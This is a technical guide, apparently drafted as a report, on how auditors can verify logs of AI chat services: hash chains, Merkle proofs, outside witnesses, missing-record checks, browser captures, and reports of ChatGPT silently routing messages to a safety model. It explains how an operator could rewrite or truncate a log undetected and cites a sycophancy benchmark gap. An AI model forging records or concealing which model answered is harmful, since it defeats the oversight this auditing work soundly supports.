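If an employee changes entry 2 to "care-3" and leaves the codes alone, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 74 where the log has 78. If the employee also changes that code to 74, the code for entry 3 is wrong, because it should now be 21 and the log has 49. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate every code from entry 2 to the end of the log.

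The toy rule has only 100 possible codes, so a forger could quickly find a different entry with the same code. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup>, and nobody has published a practical way to find such a match.

But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every code, which takes a computer only seconds for two million entries. The new chain is valid and ends in 50, and an auditor can't detect the change unless someone outside the company recorded the original final code, 46. Removing entries from the end is even easier, since the log without entry 4 is already a valid chain of three entries ending in 49. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that work on genome design, states the general rule that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The system's verifier can therefore compare the log with a final code and an entry count stored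 elsewhere.

Replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log only if the auditor also has an outside record of where the chain ended. Ojewale and colleagues omit this condition when they write that auditors can replay a chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the links, but an operator can still delete old conversations if the chain contains a hash of each text instead of the text itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses this method. When the retention period ends, the operator erases the text, adds an entry recording the erasure, and can still verify the chain.

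### Merkle trees and the 21 hashes

Checking one entry in a long chain can require recomputing thousands of others. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The system hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, called the root, remains.

With four entries A, B, C and D, the middle level has one hash for A and B together and one for C and D. If an auditor who holds the root wants to check whether C was in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, C was in the log when the operator computed the root.

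The proof needed two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,024 entries therefore needs ten, and a month of 2,000,000 messages needs about 21. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 672 bytes long, while the hashes of all the messages would take up 64 megabytes.

If the log is sealed with a Merkle tree, the operator can give a short proof that it contains the record of one conversation, without showing the auditor anyone else's. This is useful when a single customer complains. The operator can use a similar proof to show that last month's log is the unchanged beginning of this month's. With an ordinary Merkle tree, there is no equally short way to prove that a record is absent.

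### Signatures and outside witnesses

A digital signature ties a root, or the final code of a chain, to whoever holds a secret key. If the operator signs the root every night, an intruder without the key can't substitute another log, and the operator can't easily disown a root it has already handed over. But a signature offers little protection against the operator, which can rewrite the log and sign the new version with the same key.

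For that, an outside witness has to receive the latest code and the number of entries at regular intervals and store them with the time. The witness could be a timestamping service, a public transparency log, a regulator or the auditor, and it does not need to see any conversations. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using a blockchain but says other witnesses may provide similar protection. It also warns that if the operator runs an append-only log itself, others still have to trust the operator. An auditor who is told that a log is tamper-proof should therefore ask who outside the company holds its codes and when they started holding them.

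Log entries are unprotected until the next delivery to the witness. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a system that seals its log with signed Merkle roots and found that up to several hundred entries at a time had no seal yet, so a dishonest operator could have deleted them unnoticed. The support assistant receives about 2,700 messages an hour. If deliveries to the witness are hourly, an operator that learns of a bad answer within minutes might still have time to remove it from the log.

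A witness who starts in April can't vouch for what the log contained in March. An auditor who arrives after the event can at least hash the log on receipt and give both sides the hash, which prevents arguments about whether it was changed later.

### When a valid chain has records missing

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain to protect the events that reach the recorder. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder can't guarantee that it receives every event.

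*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own software. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, but a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Records can also disappear without any dishonesty. Shaw's system decides whether an AI agent's tool calls may run, and it returns each decision only after its database has saved a record of it. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways over 70 test runs and compared 155,946 requests with the log. The log contained every decision that a client had received.

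Shaw then changed one database setting so that, to save time, the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Shaw crashed the database in five more runs with this setting, and each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received. Seven decisions were lost in total, but every chain still verified. The losses were detected only because the test clients had separately logged the system's responses.

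Saving each record first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On Shaw's laptop, one customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second. The support assistant averages less than one message a second, so its operator could hardly argue that saving first is too slow.

Other systems put speed or availability first. Shaw mentions a policy engine that drops its oldest log entries when its memory fills up, and a gateway for language models whose first logging queue silently lost data in live use. An auditor should ask the engineers what happens to a request when the system can't save its record. If the request still goes ahead, the auditor should look for gaps during busy periods and outages first.

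### Sequence gaps, planted messages and outside counts

Sequence numbers are the easiest way to check for missing entries. If every message gets the next number on arrival, a missing entry leaves a gap. The gateway has to assign the numbers, because if the logging software numbers entries as it writes them, a message that never reached it leaves no gap. Losing the newest entries also leaves no gap. Some gaps are harmless, since many databases skip a number when a write fails. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* reports gaps separately from broken links and altered entries, which helps an auditor distinguish lost entries from edited ones.

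**Planted messages** test the whole path from the screen to the log. The auditor sends messages through ordinary accounts, each containing a unique phrase, records when each was sent, and later searches the log for all of them. If the system loses 0.3% of messages at random (6,000 out of 2,000,000), there is a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 planted messages will be missing. If the auditor finds all 1,000, the true loss rate is probably below 0.3%.

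The planted messages also have to resemble the ones that might go missing. Sending one every 45 minutes for a month would put at least two inside any two-hour outage. Some have to trigger the self-harm classifier, because harmless ones wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only flagged messages. A manager outside the logging team should know about those, so that staff don't spend time on an invented emergency while a real customer waits. Planted messages can't test the logs from a month that is already over.

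**Reconciliation** can reveal missing records because it compares the log with a record that someone else was already keeping. The gateway's count revealed the support assistant's 6,000 missing messages. But a gateway run by the same company is a fairly weak check, since one fault could affect both records. The company that rents out care-3 is a better source because it bills for calls. Its count will rarely equal the log's, since one message can cause two calls if the first times out. The auditor has to check for such causes before treating the difference as lost records.

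Totals can match even when entries are missing, because duplicates can offset the losses. Shaw saw 65 calls recorded twice when the system was slow, once by the client after it stopped waiting and once by the server, which was still handling the call. Matching individual entries by correlation identifier is therefore safer, provided it is done in both directions, because a search that starts only from the log will miss entries that are absent from it.

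Zhao gives a short proof that checking whether a log is complete requires some outside record. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In one, a person approved every email that an agent sent. In the other, the agent sent one more email without approval and left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no analysis of the log can distinguish the two months, even if every entry is securely signed.

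### What the 6,000 missing messages could change

In the invented log, 9,960 of the 10,000 flagged messages (99.6%) went to the safety-tuned model, compared with the claimed minimum of 99%. The auditor knows that 6,000 messages are missing but not how many of them the classifier flagged, so the result depends on what the auditor assumes about the missing messages.

| Assumption about the 6,000 | Flagged in total | Sent to the safety-tuned model | Share |
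|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as often as the rest (about 30), all misrouted | 10,030 | 9,960 | 99.3% |
| 60 flagged, all misrouted | 10,060 | 9,960 | 99.0% |
| All flagged, all misrouted | 16,000 | 9,960 | 62% |
| All flagged, all routed correctly | 16,000 | 15,960 | 99.75% |

About one in 200 logged messages is flagged. If the 6,000 missing messages resemble the rest, about 30 of them were flagged, and compliance is at least 99.3% even if the router got all 30 wrong. If all 6,000 were flagged and misrouted, compliance is 62%.

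The second row may be the most helpful to an auditor because it shows that the claim holds with up to 60 flagged and misrouted messages among the 6,000 and fails at 61. The expected number is 30, and chance alone would hardly ever produce 61, so the auditor can concentrate on whether some types of message are more likely to lose their records. This is quite possible. If the system writes its entry only after an answer arrives, messages that leave care-3 hanging would tend to be both flagged and missing.

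If the gateway's list of arrivals shows that all 6,000 missing messages came during a two-hour failure in which nothing reached the log, they are probably ordinary traffic for that time of day. They may still differ from messages sent at other times, since more people may write in despair at three in the morning than at noon.

A separate record kept by the classifier would be even better. Suppose it shows 28 flags among the missing messages. The auditor decided beforehand to count a flagged message without a recorded model as a miss, so the result is 9,960 out of 10,028, or 99.3%, and the claim holds. If no such record survives, the auditor should report the range from 62% to 99.75%, along with the likelier figure of at least 99.3% and the assumption behind it.

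### The Facebook data that left out half the users

Facebook gave the research consortium Social Science One data on how people interacted with links, so that academics could study misinformation. Researchers had used the data for two years when The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) revealed that it covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

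*Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found an error in a dataset Facebook had given researchers by comparing it with figures the company had published about its most popular posts. He was checking the dataset against a separate count, although both came from Facebook. A hash chain would not have detected the error, because nobody had altered the files. Facebook apologised and said the correction would take weeks.

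The error affected some findings more than others. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, because the omitted users clicked on fake news much less often. Their main conclusion, that the dataset overstated how much fake news people read on Facebook, still held. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the company omitted users to protect itself.

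Here, losing half the users changed a result by three percentage points, but in the invented log, losing 0.3% of messages could in the worst case change the result by 37 percentage points. The number of missing records is a poor guide to how much the result will change, which depends on how much they differ from the remaining records and how rare the events being measured are.

### The Tesla crash data that the company could not find

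A company may also report that it has no record when it has only failed to find one. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The car's computer packed its crash data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. In the resulting lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023.

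The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla searched its indexes for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data on its servers all along.

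Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car's memory also contained Tesla's confirmation of receipt. Tesla suggested switching the computer on, which could have started updates that overwrote the evidence. The expert opposed this and worked from an exact copy. Auditors who examine a device should insist on the same precaution.

People disagree about why Tesla didn't find the file. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony by a Tesla software engineer that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database, but that is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that the data was on its servers throughout. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent, and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs'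 costs of obtaining and testing the data.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla's side, listed the appeal as pending in July.

When a company says it searched and found nothing, the auditor should ask which identifiers it searched for and in which systems. It also helps to test the search on a record the company is known to have received that week, such as a crash or a chat. If the same query can't find that record, the empty result means very little. The other end of the connection may also have a record, as the car did.

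### Entries that were false from the start

A false entry passes every integrity test and may also pass a count, because the message has exactly one entry. The auditor therefore has to compare the entry's content with other evidence. For the router that writes "care-3" too early, engineers could switch care-3 off in a test copy of the system, send a flagged message and see which name the log records. The host's list of completed calls would also reveal the error, and special hardware can sometimes prove which model ran.

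Even an accurate log entry can mislead an auditor. In Shaw's main tests, the log held 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. The entries recorded the decisions correctly, but an auditor who read them as a list of actions would have counted some actions that never happened.

User fields are easily misread in the same way, because they usually identify an account, not a person. In Zhao's constructed case, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes verification, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. Either the agent or a person who shares the account may have sent the fourth. Zhao does not attribute that email to either until another record shows which program sent it.

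Hendel (2026) measured how much records without a name or date still reveal about their source and timing in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*. In one test, a classifier predicted whether two records came from the same source, such as a patient, ship or hard drive. In the other, it predicted which of two records from the same source came first. Hendel used seven public datasets, covering intensive care, hard drives, mortgages, ships, students' clicks and wind turbines, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

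The classifier recognised hard drives and mortgages almost perfectly, ships with a score of 0.955 and intensive care patients with 0.916. It still scored 0.879 on the patients when it knew only how often staff had taken each measurement, not the results. Students were much harder to recognise, at 0.660, and the score fell to 0.542 when the classifier had to tell whether two records came from one student or two similar ones. The wind data had too few turbines for this test. Scores for timing were generally lower. Mortgages scored 0.834, mostly because balances and remaining terms change predictably, and 0.549 without such columns. Students, ships and turbines scored close to chance.

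This is weak evidence about whether the user and time fields in a log are accurate, because Hendel assumed those columns were correct and used them to score the answers. An auditor could try to reverse the method and check from a log's contents whether an account belongs to one person, but none of the data came from an AI service, and the dataset most like a chat log, the students' clicks, gave the weakest signal. The implication for privacy is firmer, since someone may still be able to link records to each other after an operator removes account numbers from an export.

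Hospital datasets have many blanks, which analysts often fill by repeating the last measurement. In Hendel's results, this raised the score for recognising patients from 0.916 to 0.993, partly because the copied values recur. Logging software can fill blanks in the same way. If it repeats the last known model whenever the field is empty, ten entries that list "care-3" may come from a single observation. The auditor should ask which fields the system fills in and treat the filled-in values as missing.

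Timestamps need separate checks. An entry may record when the event happened or when the logging server received it, and after an outage these times can be hours apart. A log that uses local time skips an hour when the clocks go forward, and an auditor could mistake the gap for missing records. Planted messages also help to check timestamps, because the auditor knows when each one was sent.

An outside witness can help establish when a past entry was written. If the witness received a code covering the entry at 06:00, the entry must have existed by then. If the operator also writes the witness's signed receipts into the chain, an entry that follows the 05:00 receipt can't have been written before 05:00. Together, these limits show when the entry was written to within an hour, whatever time the operator's clock recorded.

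## Evidence that reaches the user's own browser and data export

An auditor may also find an outside record in the browser of the person who sent the message. Many chat products send the browser extra data along with the answer, sometimes including the name of the model that wrote it. If the support assistant does this, the customer who wrote at 02:14 may have a saved file that lists general-7 as the model, even if someone later changes the company's log to care-3. Customers can usually save such a file without the company's help, but the company decides what data to send and can stop sending it at any time.

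### Why a browser receives more than it shows

A chat page is a program that runs in the browser. When the user sends a message, the program passes it to the company's servers, which reply with structured data, usually in JSON. JSON is a text format that pairs each field's name with a value. The program displays some fields, such as the answer's text and citation links, and ignores the others or uses them without displaying them.

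ChatGPT sends each answer as a stream of small updates, called server-sent events, while the model is still writing. One update may add a few words to the answer, and another may contain a search query. When the user reopens the conversation later, the browser downloads a stored copy, which lacks some of the streamed data. *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, by Suganthan, who works in search engine optimisation, describes an error this caused. Suganthan could not find certain fields in stored conversations, including the results of safety checks on web addresses, and at first concluded that OpenAI had removed them. The fields were still arriving in the live stream and had never been part of the stored copy.

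The server can also blank out a field before sending it. Suganthan counted 64 hidden system messages across 30 conversations, some labeled `sources_and_filters_prompt`, and all of them arrived without their text. The label is good evidence that ChatGPT has a separate instruction about sources, but it doesn't show what the instruction is.

### Four ways to record the data

| Record | What it preserves | What it misses |
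|---|---|---|
| Network capture | Requests and replies during the session, with times, including the live stream | Anything from before the recording began |
| Saved page | The text and links on the page, and sometimes data embedded in it | Usually the live stream |
| Screenshot | What the user saw, including labels and notices | All data that the page did not display |
| Account export | Past conversations and some of their metadata | Deleted chats, and fields found only in the stream |

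To make a network capture, the auditor opens the browser's developer tools, starts recording in the network panel, sends the message, and saves the result once the answer is complete. The usual file format is HAR, which many programs can read. *mopri* (2026), a framework for checking what mobile apps send about their users, stores its recordings in the same format. Before closing the browser, the auditor should check that the saved file contains the whole reply, because browsers don't always save streamed replies in full.

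An account export can include conversations that nobody recorded at the time. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied ChatGPT's memory using exports that volunteers had obtained this way. The files contained the text of each conversation, conversation and message identifiers, timestamps, the model used and the status of the response. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected exports from 300 users, so the method isn't limited to small groups.

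OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that an export can take up to seven days and can't restore deleted chats, so a user who expects a dispute should request one before deleting anything. It also says that the download link for an export requested in settings expires 24 hours after the user receives it. Anthropic's *How can I export my Claude data* gives the same limit for its link. The auditor should record the export date because the file layout changes. A tool by Epoch AI, a research group, looks for ChatGPT conversations in one place in older exports and in another in current ones. Large accounts receive several files, so a script that reads only the first would miss the rest.

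### What to keep so that others can check it

A user can change "care-3" to "general-7" in a text editor as easily as an employee can change a log. The encryption on a web connection doesn't solve this problem, because it protects the data on its way to the browser but leaves no signature that an outsider could check later. An auditor can make a capture more convincing in several ways:

- Keep the original file untouched and work on a copy.
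- Compute a hash of the original on the same day and send it to someone else, such as a lawyer, who notes when it arrived.
- Write down the exact message, the time and time zone, the model picked, the subscription, the country, and the version of the browser or app.
- Note whether memory and custom instructions were on.
- Take a screenshot of the same answer, and request an export that includes it.
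- Ask someone with a different account to repeat the test.

As with a company's log, the hash can expose only changes made after it was computed. The message identifier allows a better check, because if the company disputes the capture, an auditor or a court can ask it to find that identifier in its own log and produce the entry.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users examining their response data found the name of a model they had not selected, `gpt-5-chat-safety`. They publicised it on 27 September, and the next day Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing a safety router. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such topics. He added that "routing happens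 on a per-message basis" and that the switch was temporary.

The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that even paying customers could not turn the feature off.

The response data added details to a router that OpenAI had already disclosed in outline. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The announcement didn't name `gpt-5-chat-safety`, give a starting date or warn that users would see no notice.

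The destination also changed. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) explains that the router would now send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. An auditor who used the October description to interpret captures from September would look for the wrong model.

### One user's analysis of 48 exchanges

The Decoder based much of its account on Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex analysed 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using the language model DeepSeek V3.1 to process the data, and published the raw exchanges. The technical evidence consists of three fields:

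| Field | Value | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| `is_autoswitcher_enabled` | `true` | A feature that switches models was on |
| `auto_switcher_race_winner` | `autoswitcher` | The feature's choice prevailed |
| `model_slug` | `gpt-5-chat-safety` | The server attributed the answer to a model of this name |

These fields support the claim that a different model answered some messages, and Turley's statement makes that fairly secure. The fields don't show how the model differed from ordinary GPT-5. It could have been a separately trained model, or the same model with a different system prompt.

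Lex goes much further and concludes that "any prompt containing emotional or persona-based context" triggers the router. Lex reached this conclusion by classifying the prompts that had gone to the safety model, but the claim also depends on whether any emotional prompts stayed with the selected model. The exchanges also come from one user, who had named the model "Nexus", and other people may write differently. The Decoder's claim that harmless emotional prompts "often" reach the safety model is more cautious, but one person's 48 exchanges can't establish how often this happens to users in general.

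Lex also describes a pair of prompts as an A/B test. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. The second prompt adds both praise and a name, so the pair can't show which of them mattered, if either did. The earlier messages may also have differed, and OpenAI had said that its router used the context of the conversation. A single pair also can't rule out chance. If the router had switched half of all messages at random, this result would have occurred a quarter of the time. A better test would send each prompt perhaps 20 times, after the same earlier messages every time, and would add the praise and the name separately.

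One of Lex's examples is more informative. The router sent "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus" to the safety model, although the message contains no sign of distress. This shows that the router doesn't react only to messages expressing acute distress, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's September announcement, which mentioned acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation. The router may also have made a mistake or reacted to something earlier in the chat.

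The analysis is weakest on motive. Lex describes the router as a "para-social relationship moderator" that punishes adults for harmless affection, and argues that OpenAI's explanation was an after-the-fact attempt to justify it. None of the three fields records why OpenAI built the router. Evidence of motive would have to come from design documents, approvals of the router's settings, or staff. Lex also suggests that the switching might be a deceptive trade practice. The fields could help prove what happened, but a court would also have to consider what OpenAI had told its customers.

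### An unconfirmed report about GPT-5.5

A later complaint on OpenAI's community forum is based on an account export. LyraHalewick's *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* reports that the user selected GPT-5.5 Thinking, but from 29 April every answer was labelled GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the export, `default_model_slug` contained the newer model's name, while `resolved_model_slug` contained the older model's name for every message.

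These fields suggest that the older model answered, but a faulty label could also produce them. Another user in the thread found that the Android app labeled a message GPT-5.5 while the web browser labeled the same message GPT-5.4. This user also asked the model to identify itself at least 20 times, and it always named the model the user had selected. Turley had said in September that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but a model can repeat a name from its instructions, so its answer doesn't establish which model responded.

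LyraHalewick, a translator, also noticed a sudden change in tone on 29 April. A blind test, with LyraHalewick sorting unlabelled answers from before and after that date, would have provided stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff escalated the case but gave no explanation in the thread. About two weeks later, both users reported that the label was back to GPT-5.5. The label would have changed back whether OpenAI had corrected the routing or only the label.

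OpenAI documents one kind of model switch much better than others. Its *Cyber Safety* says that API request logs show when Codex, its coding product, falls back to GPT-5.2 for security reasons. A user quoted one of these log entries in *Ask HN* (2026).

### Search traces from 4,238 answers

Response data can also reveal much of what ChatGPT did during a web search. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) captured the streams of 4,238 answers between 29 March and 29 July 2026. They used 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, from a public collection of questions people had asked AI search systems. The questions were divided equally among looking up facts, combining information, analysis and recommendations. The researchers asked each question 20 times with GPT-5.3 Instant and 20 times with GPT-5.5 Instant. They also tested two other settings, but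 OpenAI retired both before the researchers could finish, so the figures for those settings cover fewer questions.

| ChatGPT setting | Questions | Runs | Runs with visible queries | Queries per run | Main pages retrieved per run | Pages cited per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 32 | 547 | 547 | 2.36 | 39.38 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 80 | 1,600 | 1,339 | 1.06 | 18.74 | 5.55 |
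| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30 | 491 | 491 | 11.82 | 73.51 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1.45 | 23.47 | 6.53 |

With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT retrieved about 23 main pages for each answer and cited six or seven. These counts don't give the exact share of pages cited, because Jiang and colleagues also count supporting pages attached to a citation, which the user may not see listed separately. Even so, most of the pages a search returned never appeared as citations.

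A trace of the traveller's search for a hotel in Lyon might therefore list the page of complaints about noise. It wouldn't show that the model had read the whole page, because a search often returns only a title and a short excerpt.

The traces also show how ChatGPT rewrites questions. In the runs with visible queries, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, 67.0% of the GPT-5.3 runs and 69.6% of the GPT-5.5 runs searched only in English. Someone who asked in Chinese could easily have assumed that ChatGPT had looked for Chinese sources.

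Jiang and colleagues couldn't see the queries in 261 of the 1,600 GPT-5.3 runs. They say only that the data was unavailable, which doesn't mean that no search took place. Among the 1,339 visible runs, 83 (6.2%) used more than one query. The share across all 1,600 runs could be anywhere from 5.2%, if none of the hidden runs did so, to 21.5%, if all of them did. Even the highest figure is below GPT-5.5's 31.3%, but the difference between the models could be much smaller than it is in the visible runs.

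ChatGPT switched to a fallback model without notice in two sessions, after 14 successful runs in one and 16 in the other. An auditor who recorded the model only at the start would have attributed the later answers to the wrong model, so the model field is worth checking in every reply.

A single capture also gives little information about what the next search will retrieve. With GPT-5.3, 40.8% of the addresses retrieved for a question appeared in only one of its 20 runs. With GPT-5.5, the share was 44.5%. If the traveller's capture lacks the page about noise, another user who asked the same question may still have received an answer based on that page.

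### What OpenAI confirmed about the exposed data

Providers seldom confirm what their undocumented fields are. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) obtained such a confirmation from OpenAI when they reported ChatGPT's browser data as a possible security problem. Between 22 September and 27 October 2025, they had used their own browser extension to save the data behind ChatGPT's web searches. It contained the search queries, the addresses retrieved and cited, timestamps, and the output of a classifier that judged whether a question needed more searching. Any logged-in user could see this data in the browser's developer tools without bypassing any security.

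OpenAI at first treated the report as information and not as a vulnerability. After the researchers followed up and supplied samples from different periods, it confirmed two separate exposures:

- **The classifier's full response.** In autumn 2025 this included the classifier's configuration, its thresholds and internal model identifiers. OpenAI has since stopped sending the classifier's results to users outside the company. A few internal fields were still present when Guerra and colleagues submitted their paper. OpenAI called their exposure unintended and said it was working to remove them.
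- **The search data.** OpenAI continues to send the queries, retrieved addresses and lists of citations on purpose, because the web page needs them to display the answer.

An auditor can therefore treat the search data as something OpenAI knowingly sends and its own product uses. That makes it more reliable than a leftover field that could have been wrong for months without anyone noticing. The data may still be incomplete, since the page may need only part of what the servers recorded.

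OpenAI's response also made auditing harder, because the data it had exposed by accident included classifier thresholds, which are useful for checking a classifier's decisions. A company will probably close an exposure once an auditor reports it, so the auditor should save a dated copy of the relevant data first.

### Fields that change or vanish

OpenAI has changed this data repeatedly without warning. Search Engine Journal's *The Shortcut Behind Some AI Optimization Tools* reports that a field containing ChatGPT's search queries disappeared when GPT-5.3 Instant came out on 3 March 2026. Several commercial tools that depended on the field stopped working. It was unclear whether OpenAI had removed it deliberately or as a side effect of the new model. However, Jiang and colleagues later found the queries in most of their GPT-5.3 runs.

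According to Suganthan, on 21 July OpenAI deleted `result_source`, a field that identified the service used to fetch each page. Its values had differed between accounts. A paying user in the United Arab Emirates saw one commercial service for 558 of 595 results, a free user in Italy saw another for every result, and a user in Germany saw Microsoft's Bing, which never appeared for the other two. An auditor who examined only one of these accounts could have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about ChatGPT as a whole.

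Another change came between 16 and 20 August. Suganthan, in *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks*, found that search requests had changed from JSON to short lines of text separated by vertical bars, and that a field listing the queries was gone. Search Engine Land had reported the opposite change in format when GPT-5.3 arrived. A script that looked only for the old field would have found no queries after the August change, although ChatGPT was still searching. Suganthan could date the change to within four days only by comparing copies saved before and after it.

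A change in disclosure can also look like a change in behaviour. In August 2026 Searchable, a company that tracks how AI products mention brands, found that the number of pages ChatGPT showed as consulted had risen overnight from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. Searchable acknowledged that ChatGPT might have been doing more research or just disclosing more of it. Response data can't show which, but OpenAI's server logs probably could.

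### Terms of service and the law

Looking at data an auditor's own browser has already received carries little legal risk in most places, but automated collection carries more. Terms of service commonly forbid automated data extraction, reverse engineering and attempts to bypass usage limits. An auditor who saves a few conversations by hand is much safer than one whose script sends thousands of messages.

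Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting data slowly. Jiang and colleagues spaced out their requests and captured only their own sessions. Guerra and colleagues sent fewer requests when ChatGPT temporarily limited the accounts they were using, and did not try to evade the limit.

A company that objects to automated auditing is most likely to close the auditor's account, which could also cut off access to past conversations. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political adverts that volunteers saw. Auditors who plan to automate their work should export their data and get legal advice first.

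The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break its rule on exceeding authorised access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. Users are therefore unlikely to be prosecuted for reading their own response data, but a company can still sue them for breach of contract, and other countries have their own laws. An export is usually the safest source because the company provides it, and in the EU the user has a legal right to a copy of their data.

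### Protecting the people in the files

Someone who receives a network capture that still contains cookies could use them to enter the owner's account. *The Environmental Costs of Surveillance Capitalism* (2026), which recorded web traffic from social media platforms, explains that websites use cookies to keep track of logged-in sessions. Before sharing a capture, the auditor should remove cookies and access codes, and log out of the session that produced them. Jiang and colleagues also removed session identifiers, request identifiers and device details from the traces they released, and replaced the identifiers their analysis needed with pseudonyms.

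Conversations need more care because they often describe people who never agreed to take part, such as a friend who is ill or a manager in a dispute with the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) drew on 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Software removed email addresses and access codes from the files and replaced names, places and phone numbers in the messages with general labels. So many conversations have to be cleaned automatically, but software can miss an unusual name.

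The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned donors that some risk to confidentiality would remain, and that the researchers could not delete a donated history later because they would keep no link between the person and the data. Cutting that link protects donors, but in an audit it would also prevent anyone from checking a disputed message against the donor's account. An auditor can instead keep the original file, with its message identifiers, under restricted access and publish a cleaned copy with the original's hash. If the company disputes the published version, a court or an independent expert can then examine the original without exposing the donor publicly.

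## Testing the backend through repeated queries

Even if a company stops sending model names to the browser and refuses to share its logs, an auditor can send its product many messages, analyze the answers statistically, and infer something about the servers. Most researchers who do this use the API, where a script can send thousands of questions cheaply. Their results apply to the product only if it behaves like the API, which several groups checked in 2026.

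### Whether API tests stand for the product

Wang and colleagues probably made the most careful comparison, finding an average gap of 3.4 percentage points in the API's favour across seven systems. They collected the answers between March and May 2026. To reduce the risk that a company updated its model between the two tests of a question, their software prepared the question in a fresh chat for every system and, once all were ready, submitted them within seconds. They ran each question five times. They also switched off memory and tools, except for web search in Gemini, which they could not disable. They instead asked Gemini not to search, which is a weaker control.

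All seven systems scored lower in the chat product than through the API, by an average of 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). The gap varied widely by benchmark. It was 11.9 points on the sycophancy test and averaged about 2.4 points across the other eight benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the gap was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT.

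The access route can change which of two systems scores better. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% vs. 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% vs. 93.9%). A school that used the API scores to choose the less biased chat product would have picked the wrong one.

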